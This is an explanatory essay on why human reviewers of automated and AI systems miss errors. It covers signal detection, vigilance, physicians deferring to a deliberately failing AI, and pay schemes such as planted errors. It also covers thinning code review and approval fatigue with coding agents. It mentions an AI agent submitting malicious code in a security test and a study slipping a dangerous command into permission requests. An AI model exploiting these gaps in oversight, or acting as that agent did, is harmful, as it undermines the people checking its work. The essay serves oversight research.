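*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

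### What an ideal reviewer would miss

A missed error is not necessarily a lapse, because even a perfectly attentive reviewer would catch a smaller share of errors as errors became rarer. She would be right to demand more evidence before rejecting anything, and signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much more.

Suppose that after studying an output, the reviewer scores how suspicious it looks. Correct outputs score 0 on average and wrong outputs score higher, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages is her sensitivity, written d′. If d′ is 2, the curves overlap, so a few correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. Concentrating on the decision won't remove the overlap. She can choose only the threshold (the criterion of the earlier section), the score above which she rejects an output.

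The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. A score of x is more typical of wrong outputs than of correct ones by a factor L(x), called the likelihood ratio. She should reject an output when

p × L(x) × (harm of a miss) > (1 − p) × (harm of a false rejection).

For two bell curves of equal width, L(x) = exp(d′x − d′²/2). Solving for x gives

best threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (harm of a false rejection)/(harm of a miss) ].

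With d′ = 2, an error rate of 10% and equal harms, the expression in square brackets is 9 and the threshold is 1 + ½ ln 9, or about 2.10. Wrong outputs score 2 on average, so more than half of them fall below the threshold and the ideal reviewer accepts them. The table adds two other cases.

| Error rate | Harm of a miss relative to a false rejection | Best threshold | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
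|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Equal | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | Equal | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50 times as bad | 1.34 | 74% | 9% |

The reviewer in the first row is almost the same as the one in the opening section, who made the results worse at a 1% error rate because she kept her threshold where it was. The ideal reviewer avoids that by raising her threshold so far that she hardly rejects anything, so her review only raises accuracy from 99% to about 99.05%.

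If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false rejection, which could easily be true of a brain haemorrhage, the same reviewer should catch 74% of the errors at the same 1% error rate. She would do so by rejecting on weaker evidence, with no change in her eyesight, skill or effort. So a low detection rate can mean that a reviewer's threshold is set for different harms from the ones patients face.

The lower threshold may be hard to maintain. In every 1,000 outputs, she correctly rejects about 7 and wrongly rejects about 89, or roughly twelve wrong rejections for each correct one. A reviewer who hears about each false alarm from an irritated colleague, but seldom hears about a miss, has a strong incentive to let her threshold rise again.

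### Strict or inattentive?

A fall in detection can therefore have several causes, and the number of misses alone doesn't tell them apart. Suppose the reviewer in the first row of the last table drops from catching 46% of errors to catching 23%. Each of these would produce that result:

| What changed | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| She demands more evidence (threshold up from 2.10 to 2.74) | 23% | 0.3% |
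| She looks properly at half of the outputs and accepts the rest unseen | 23% | 0.9% |
| She is worse at telling right from wrong (d′ down from 2 to 1.36) | 23% | 1.8% |

In principle, an experimenter can identify the cause from the last column. But these rates are so low that 200 correct outputs would yield about one false rejection in the first case, two in the second and four in the third, so random variation could easily hide the difference.

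This is roughly why researchers have argued for sixty years about the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* recounts that Broadbent and Gregory concluded in 1963 that people become stricter during a session but don't lose sensitivity. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported a loss of sensitivity. Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity declines only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. The review casts doubt on this last result, partly because many of the experiments produced so few false alarms. It adds that people who stop attending for part of a session (the middle row of the table) would look like people who had become both stricter and less sensitive.

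The evidence that rarity makes people stricter is firmer. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, a row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and people had to report when one disk was slightly larger than the rest. This happened on 2% to 36% of trials, depending on the condition. When larger disks were more common, people reported them correctly more often, but also reported more that weren't there. Cox describes the same pattern in visual search, where rarity typically lowers both correct detections and false alarms. The theory predicts this pattern for a reviewer who adjusts her threshold sensibly.

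Changing the question separates the effect of the threshold from that of inattention more clearly. Becker and colleagues describe a study by Taylor and colleagues that asked people to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, and when there was a target, people often picked it. Gillies and Kosovicheva then added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked really was a target, and the effect came back. People had already found the most suspicious item by then, so inattention during the search is unlikely to explain why they rejected it.

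But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention lapses. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, 1,420 times each. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, people reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. The researchers gave no feedback on accuracy, so that people wouldn't connect their lapses with their mistakes.

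People missed more Ts when Ts were rare, which is the usual low-prevalence effect. They also missed more when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, knowing how rare Ts were added little to predictions of who would miss one. The researchers conclude that mind wandering explains much of the effect.

The low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering on displays with a T, but on displays without one there was no clear difference between the groups. This is odd, because nobody knows before searching whether a display contains a T, so if rarity makes minds wander, it should do so on both kinds of display. Perhaps people partly judge whether they were concentrating by how the search went, in which case some of the reported mind wandering is a consequence of the miss. The experimenters also didn't control whose mind wandered, so the result is a correlation.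 It seems safe to say that lapses of attention cause some of the misses, but much less safe to say they cause most of them.

Eye tracking measures where people look without relying on their own reports. Dewis and colleagues cite earlier eye-movement studies in which people often never looked directly at the rare targets they missed. In the same searches, people were also more likely to dismiss a target they did look at when it was rare than when it was common.

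Rewards are of limited help in telling the causes apart. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that unequal rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones, although prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted. The improvement could mean that reviewers lowered their thresholds for targets with higher rewards, as an ideal reviewer would, or just that the rewards kept them alert.

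The distinction determines what a hospital should fix. If the radiologist is too strict about what she flags, the hospital can tell her how much worse a miss is than a false alarm and stop penalising false alarms. If her attention has lapsed, neither will do much, and she needs breaks or fewer competing tasks.

### Physicians with a failing AI

The experiments above mostly used simple signals and students or volunteers. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system going wrong (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). Their 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each sound.

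The instructions described the system as 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its recommendations by hand so that they got worse with every block of ten recordings. Half of the recordings in each block were normal, and the researchers had checked in a pilot study that the blocks were about equally difficult.

| Block | AI accuracy | Physicians' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
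| 2 | 60% | Above the AI's, below their unaided level |
| 3 | 50% | Above the AI's, below their unaided level |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3% |

Review lowered accuracy in the first block because the AI was more accurate than the physicians checking it. The physicians scored 81.5%, but would have scored 90% by accepting every recommendation. The AI made only one error in that block, so the shortfall must come from correct recommendations that they overturned. They rejected about 10% of the correct recommendations if nobody caught the error, and about 21% if everybody did.

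Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, and each case had only two possible answers, so physicians were right whenever they rejected the recommendation. Their accuracy was therefore the share of errors they caught. They caught 58%, while random guessing would have caught 50%.

Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the system fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while the system went from nearly always right to always wrong.

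Schlicker and colleagues also tested judge-first review, a form of "cognitive forcing" in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. Half the participants classified each heart sound on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first. The researchers expected the judge-first group to catch more errors.

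In the last block, the judge-first group was right 52.1% of the time and the other group 64.6%. Accuracy varied so much within each group that this gap is less than two standard errors, so it's weak evidence that judging first does harm. It is better evidence against a large benefit, at least for this task.

The judge-first group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the beginning, so the physicians could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts. But the accuracy of their final answers fell below that of their initial ones, which means they switched from right answers to the AI's wrong ones more often than from wrong answers to the AI's right ones. Their confidence in their initial answers also dropped sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians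 to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system.

None of the three effects in this section explains the result well. The session was short, errors were far from rare after the first block, and the physicians had no competing task. The result looks more like automation bias. In the flight simulator, by contrast, people caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. Perhaps a malfunction in the simulator was clear to anyone who looked, while even an attentive listener can be unsure about a heart murmur. Freeing up a reviewer's attention helps only if she has good enough evidence to overrule the machine.

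Radiologists showed similar deference in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experiment can't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to this deference, since every radiologist saw them.

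It isn't clear how much of the drop in the heart-sound experiment came from confusing pictures, because in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. Every participant also saw the blocks in the same order. Over a third of the participants described as physicians hadn't yet qualified, although experience made no measurable difference to the results.

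### From the laboratory to the ward

Laboratory tasks are probably easier than real review in some ways. Someone searching for a T knows what the target looks like, while a reviewer may have no idea what form an AI's next error will take. Targets and errors are also more common in the laboratory than in practice. The rare target in Dewis and colleagues' study appeared in one display in ten, and the suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' study were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Experimenters need rates like these to collect enough misses to analyse, but the results don't show how people perform when errors occur once in a thousand cases.

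In other ways, laboratory experiments put reviewers at a disadvantage. A volunteer has little reason to treat a missed T as 50 times worse than a false alarm, whereas a radiologist may well treat a missed bleed that way. The radiologist also knows the patient's symptoms and can order another test. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording, its visualisation, and a few facts such as the patient's age group and sex.

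The largest difference between these experiments and real use is duration. Mackworth's sessions lasted two hours and the flight simulations 30 minutes each, but a hospital may use a tool for years. No experiment described here shows whether complacency levels off after the first hour or keeps growing over months of good performance by the tool.

A tool's decline may also be slower and less regular than the one Schlicker and colleagues staged. Tan and colleagues describe automation that degrades silently, so operators must infer the drop from sparse and partly random errors while they work. Even a perfectly attentive radiologist would struggle to do this. If a tool's error rate doubles from 1% to 2% and she reads 50 of its reports a day, she can expect one error a day instead of one every two days, and she will miss some of those. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers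 share the job of monitoring for such changes, since they can track the system's results across many patients.

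## Why careful checking pays less as the AI improves

Even a well-rested, undistracted radiologist with no other work might decide that rereading every scan isn't worth it. Suppose a careful check takes her five minutes and catches half of all errors. If the AI is wrong on 10% of scans, she finds one error for every 100 minutes of checking. If it is wrong on 0.1%, she finds one for every 10,000 minutes, or about four working weeks. She spends the time on each check, while most of the benefit goes to patients and the hospital.

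### The contracting paradox

An employer usually can't see how carefully a reviewer checks, but it can sometimes see whether the final result was correct, so it pays for correct results. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves everything collects nearly all of that pay. To make careful checking worthwhile for the reviewer, the employer has to pay more as the AI improves, roughly in inverse proportion to the error rate. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox.

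A summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways a rational employer might respond. The employer could delay adopting the AI, use it without a reviewer and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps reviewers engaged. The last option makes sense only if the savings on pay outweigh the harm from the extra errors.

The underlying idea appears in an older theory by the economist Susan Athey, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*. In her theory, a better AI can hurt a firm if employees respond by trying less, so a firm may sometimes want to leave people in charge even when the AI decides better, because being in charge motivates them to pay attention.

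### Paying for right answers

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalises Bastani and Cachon's result. In its model, the reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e). The AI is wrong with probability p, and when it is, she catches and corrects the error with probability h(e). The harder she is already working, the more extra effort adds to her cost and the less it adds to her chance of catching an error. She never changes a right answer to a wrong one (f = 0), so accuracy after review is 1 − p(1 − h(e)).

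Suppose the employer pays R for each correct output. Her expected pay, minus the cost of her effort, is

R × [1 − p(1 − h(e))] − c(e).

Effort affects her pay only when the AI is wrong. A little more effort therefore earns her R × p × h′(e) and costs her c′(e), where the primes denote rates of change, and she raises her effort until the two are equal. In the simple case h(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, this gives e = pR. To get an effort of 0.5, which catches half of the errors, the employer has to set R = 0.5/p.

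| Error rate | Pay per correct output (R) | Expected pay at effort 0.5 | Expected pay for approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

In the same arbitrary units, her effort costs her 0.125. Checking raises her expected pay by 0.25 in every row. In the last row, the employer spends almost 500 per output to create that difference, because nearly all of the money pays for answers the AI got right by itself. There are also fewer errors to prevent, and the employer's total spending per prevented error rises from 95 in the first row to about a million in the last.

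Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is linear in the number of correct outputs, the expected payment must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. Random spot checks don't lower this minimum, because an employer that verifies one output in ten has to pay ten times as much for each correct answer it verifies.

They also prove a weaker bound for any payment rule that depends only on which outputs turned out to be right, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the expected payment must be at least a constant times ln(1/p). As p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold and ln(1/p) only threefold, but both grow without limit as p approaches zero.

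These results assume a fixed number of outputs. In the worked example, an employer could do better by judging longer runs as errors get rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, it could pay about 824 if all of 1,000 outputs are right, and nothing otherwise. A reviewer who approves everything would be paid 37% of the time, and one who makes an effort of 0.5 would be paid 61% of the time. An effort of 0.5 is her best choice, and her expected pay is about 500 for the whole run instead of for each output. But the employer would have to know the right answer to all 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who did exactly what it wanted would still get nothing 39% of the time.

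### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers to catch planted errors. The employer replaces the AI's output with a wrong one on a random share ρ of tasks, and pays the reviewer a bonus b each time she corrects one. She doesn't know which tasks these are, so she has to check every task to find the planted errors.

Her expected bonus per task is ρ × b × h(e), and she chooses the effort at which ρ × b × h′(e) = c′(e), so her effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. In the worked example, her effort is ρb. If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10, her effort is 0.5 and her expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task. This is the same 0.25 that motivated her before, but the employer no longer has to also reward her for the AI's correct answers.

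The bonus keeps her checking, but it doesn't make the checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 10%, the employer pays about 5 in bonuses for each real error she catches. At 0.1%, it pays about 530. The employer also has to produce the planted errors, and she spends a twentieth of her time on them.

The scheme fails if a reviewer can recognise planted errors at a glance. She would then collect an average bonus of 0.5 per task, twice as much as the honest reviewer, without checking anything else. Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors either by altering the AI's outputs or by reusing mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. Altered outputs are easy to produce in bulk but may not look like the AI's own errors, while reused mistakes look natural but require the employer to have a stock of them.

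In a yes-or-no task, reviewers could also cheat by rejecting every answer, which would earn them every bonus with no effort. The model excludes this by assuming that reviewers never reject right answers. A real scheme would therefore need a penalty for false rejections.

Yin and colleagues tested their approach on survey and protein data and report that it cut the cost of a sufficiently precise statistical estimate by roughly 70% to 80%. However, they assumed that the people labelling the data respond to pay exactly as in the worked example, so the savings don't show how real reviewers would behave.

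### Fines, liability and professional pride

The model also assumes that pay can't be negative. If the employer could impose fines, accuracy-based incentives would be cheap in theory. At an error rate of 0.1%, fining the reviewer 500 for each wrong result motivates her as much as paying her 500 for each right one, and at an effort of 0.5 she would expect to lose only 0.25 per output. But the fine is 4,000 times the cost of her effort on one output. Few employees would accept that, especially since they would miss half of the errors even if they made the effort the employer wanted.

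Legal liability works somewhat like a fine. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use a theoretical model to study whether the developers or the operators of an AI system should be liable when its false outputs cause harm. They find that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. A hospital that is liable for missed bleeds still has to get its radiologist to look for them.

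Radiologists have reasons besides money to check scans. The Wharton summary claims that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. In the model, that depends on the norm. Dread of missing a bleed works like the reward R. It matters only when the tool is wrong, so it motivates less checking as errors get rarer. Pride in always reading the whole scan doesn't depend on the error rate, and it effectively makes checking less of a burden. If this is right, norms about how to do the work should keep radiologists checking at error rates too low for norms about results to do so.

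Fatigue has the opposite effect because it makes effort harder. If effort becomes twice as hard late in a shift, the planted-error bonus in the example leads to an effort of 0.25 instead of 0.5. With a fixed bonus, the last scans of the day would therefore be checked least carefully.

### What happened when researchers changed the pay

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested how people respond to different pay schemes. They start from a person who knows how likely she and the AI each are to be right. She earns γ for a right answer, loses β for a wrong one, and bears a cost λ if she works out the answer herself. She does best to accept the AI's answer whenever

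AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose a worker earns 6 pence for a right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one, and she values the effort of working out the answer herself at a penny. If the AI's answer is 60% likely to be right and hers would be 75% likely, she is still better off accepting the AI's, which is worth 3.6 pence on average, compared with 3.5 pence for her own after subtracting the effort. Her employer would see this as over-reliance, even though it serves her own interests.

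In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images. They saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and chose whether to accept the answer or identify the object themselves. The researchers divided them into three groups with different pay schemes but the same maximum earnings.

| Pay | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images finished |
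|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6p per right answer | 50.5% | 17.3% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| 3p, plus 3p for solving it oneself | 13.0% | 45.4% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| 3p, plus 6p for solving it oneself when the AI is unsure | 19.9% | 31.8% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Pay clearly changed what people did. But under the 3p bonus, people often chose to solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway, so much of their apparent independence wasn't real. Some must have agreed with the AI, but others said they did this for the bonus.

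It is much less clear that either bonus affected accuracy. The targeted bonus raised it by one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is normally far too small to distinguish from chance with 60 people per group. Holstein and colleagues report it as highly significant, but their weighting seems to treat the sample as much larger than it was. The result is more promising for images on which people tend to beat the AI. Accuracy on those rose from 49.9% to 57.3%, although with groups of this size that could still be chance.

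People with the targeted bonus also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by images finished gives about 15.4 right answers per person, compared with 16.3 under ordinary pay. The researchers chose images on which the AI was often wrong, so the experiment doesn't test how pay affects performance when errors are rare.

### When an AI replaces a co-worker

Colleagues can also keep each other working. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) models a team whose members work one after another, each seeing whether the previous one made an effort. The manager sees only whether the project succeeds and pays wages only if it does. In an all-human team, she can set wages so that anyone who sees the previous worker slacking will slack too. The threat of this chain reaction discourages slacking, so she can pay less. An AI that always makes an effort stops the chain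 reaction, because it works even when the previous worker slacked.

Suppose a three-person project succeeds 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the time when zero, one, two or three members make an effort, and effort costs each person 1. The wage that keeps someone working is 1 divided by how much the chance of success would fall if they made no effort.

| Team | First worker's wage | Middle worker's wage | Last worker's wage |
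|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 1.43 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| AI replaces the last worker | 1.67 | 2.50 | – |
| AI replaces the middle worker | 2.50 | – | 2.50 |

In the all-human team, if the middle worker slacks, the last one does too, and the chance of success falls from 80% to 20%. With an AI in the last position, the chance falls only to 40%, so the middle worker has less to lose by slacking and needs a higher wage to keep working. An AI in the middle position is worse for the manager, because it keeps the first worker's slacking from leading anyone else to slack. The best policy in the paper never replaces the middle worker, and it assigns the AI to the other positions at random instead of permanently.

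The theory is about effort and assumes that the AI works as well as a person, so it doesn't show what happens when the AI makes mistakes. But it suggests that if a hospital replaces the colleagues who would notice radiologists cutting corners with AI, the radiologists might have less incentive to work hard, even though their own jobs haven't changed.

### When checking less is the right response

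A reviewer who checks a very reliable tool less often may be using her time well. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes a warning by Moray and Inagaki from 2000 that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Their argument concerns optimal sampling. Someone watching several things has to decide how often to look at each, and even the best schedule will miss some failures. As in the flight-simulator experiment, we can't call a reviewer complacent without knowing how often she should have looked.

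Comparing the time a check takes with the time a later correction would take, as in the opening section, also gives the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile. If a five-minute check catches half of the errors and each missed error takes 20 hours to fix, this threshold is about 0.8%. If a missed error is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.008%, and the reviewer should check everything even from a tool that is wrong once in a thousand cases.

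*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best monitoring schedule for people in a flight simulation with one automated task. Judged by this model, people in earlier experiments who had constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others but improved over time, which doesn't fit the idea that they had grown complacent. However, the best schedule was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was, so high reliability was no reason to look less often in that task.

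An experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) also supports selective checking. People who checked facts online with help from an AI made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases alone and to give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This depends on the AI being less confident in the cases where it is more likely to be wrong.

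The case for checking less fails when the reviewer has less at stake than the people she is protecting. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker with no biases who chooses whether to give a task to an AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result. In the paper's illustrative example, the difference between success and failure matters almost twice as much to the institution as to the worker, while the institution bears only 30% of the burden of effort.

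By their formulas, a worker of moderate efficiency (α = 1 and β = 0.5 in their notation) puts in 68% of the maximum verification effort when the AI is right 65% of the time, and the institution would prefer 100%. When the AI is right 95% of the time, she doesn't verify at all, but the institution would still prefer 75%. Both want less checking of the more accurate AI, but the worker cuts back much further.

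A worker may also misjudge how good the AI is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If she judges the AI correctly, she can spend less effort on each project as it improves and complete more of them, so total performance rises. If she overestimates the AI, she can cut her effort on each project so much that a better AI lowers total performance over some range of AI quality. If she underestimates it, total performance still rises, but more slowly.

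Experience won't necessarily correct a user's misjudgment of an AI's reliability. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) finds that people judge an AI partly by how hard its tasks are for humans, so a tool that solves difficult cases can seem safe on easy ones. Qi and Wang cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people supervising a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. Someone who stops checking gets no new evidence about the tool. Checking a small random sample can therefore be worthwhile to find out whether the error rate has changed, even when no single check would justify the effort.

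The simple calculation also assumes that a missed error does no harm beyond its own case. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) cites experiments in which a language model became less accurate on later steps when its context contained wrong earlier ones. This didn't happen with the tested versions that reasoned before answering. When one error leads to others, catching it early prevents those too, so a reviewer who considers only the average error rate will check too little.

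## Reviewing the work of AI agents

A programmer who gives a task to an AI agent has to check a long sequence of actions, whereas a radiologist checks one finished report at a time. The agent reads files, edits code, runs commands and retries whatever fails, and any of these steps can go wrong. Most of the evidence about reviewing agents comes from programming. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering made up nearly half of a sample of about a million actions by agents running on Claude, the company's AI model.

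Like the radiologist, the programmer is usually both user and overseer. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that it is hard to be both. The programmer wants her feature finished, but she also has to judge whether each step towards it is safe. To do that properly, she would have to follow the agent's plans, written reasoning, tool choices and tool outputs, which all appear faster than she can read. She may be unable to answer even a simple question, such as why the agent changed course.

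Even when errors are rare at each step, the chance of at least one error grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, errors are independent, and no later step repairs an earlier one. A 50-step task has about a 60% chance of being error-free. A reviewer who approves each step separately sees an error in about one of every hundred requests, and this rarity makes her more likely to miss it (the low-prevalence effect). If she reviews whole tasks instead, about four in ten contain an error, but she has to find it among 50 steps.

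### How much one person can review

A reviewer has enough time to review every request properly if the number of requests per hour, multiplied by the minutes a proper review takes, is no more than the minutes she has each hour.

Suppose a programmer's agent asks for approval 40 times an hour and a proper review takes two minutes. Reviewing every request would take 80 minutes per hour. If her own work leaves her 30 minutes an hour for reviews, she can properly review 15 requests. Suppose she catches 80% of the errors in those 15 and approves the other 25 unread. The table shows what happens as she runs more agents.

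| Agents | Requests per hour | Minutes needed per hour | Share properly reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 2 | 80 | 160 | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 160 | 320 | 9% | 7.5% |

Her skill is the same in every row. She could glance at every request, but with four agents she would have 11 seconds for each. She could also make the agent wait until she has properly reviewed each request, but then a single agent would run at three-eighths of its speed, and she presumably bought it to save time. The calculation is also generous because it assumes that her attention never drifts to her other work, whereas people's attention did drift in the flight simulator.

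### A company that doubled its output

Software teams reviewed code long before AI agents existed. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this procedure at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

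The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of developers also grew, so the total volume was 3.1 times as large. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

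| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The change is larger in absolute numbers. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end, so the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have become lazier. One would expect this pattern if they were already doing as much careful review as they could and quickly approved the extra pull requests. But approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since good code may need no comment.

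Reviewers also didn't approve AI-authored code more readily than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-authored ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. Human review became thinner across the whole company because there was so much more code.

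### What flat revert rates show

Two standard measures gave no sign that more bad code got through. The merge rate (the share of pull requests that the company accepts) and the revert rate (the share that undo an earlier one) both stayed roughly flat.

The merge rate is the weaker evidence, because lenient reviewers accept bad code as well as good. The revert rate is better, since it depends on what happens after the merge, but it counts only errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo. If d is the share of merged errors that meet this fate, then

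revert rate ≈ p × (1 − h) × d.

The invented figures below all give a revert rate of 2%.

| | Error rate (p) | Detection rate (h) | Noticed and undone (d) | Errors merged per 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50 |
| Better code, weaker review | 6.7% | 25% | 40% | 50 |
| Same code, weaker review, fewer errors noticed | 10% | 25% | 27% | 75 |

In the second row, quality hasn't changed because the AI writes better code than people did. In the third, 50% more errors get through, but the revert rate doesn't show the increase. The share of errors that are reverted could fall because the new errors are subtler, or because developers who can produce code with little effort write a fix instead of reverting the change.

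That last possibility fits He and colleagues' estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Without the company's records of reported bugs, they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Another of their results points the other way, since in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature.

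He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, which seems right because a collapse would probably have shown up in the reverts. But slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, could take longer to appear than their study lasted. Users are also affected by the total number of errors, and at a constant error rate after review, three times as much code contains three times as many errors.

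### Review in open projects

The company had unusually generous AI budgets, so its experience may not be typical. Public code provides broader but less consistent evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI, and finds that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, whether or not the code showed traces of AI use. Pull requests with traces of AI were also less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

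*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. When people used AI, contributors with little ownership of the code got their work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, which is the reverse of the pattern for work done without AI. This is hard to defend as a policy, because contributors with little ownership presumably know less about what their changes might break.

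By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five coding agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although reviewers merged them faster. It interprets the additional comments as a sign of closer engagement. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments, so comment counts measure human attention only if they exclude bots.

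Human review can still stop a serious attack. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a human maintainer rejected malicious code that an AI agent had submitted to an open-source project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission while they work, before there is a finished pull request to review. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of the requests at the time, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

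A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers have stopped reading the requests. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. To find out whether reviewers are reading, someone has to give them a request they should refuse.

In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for it. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

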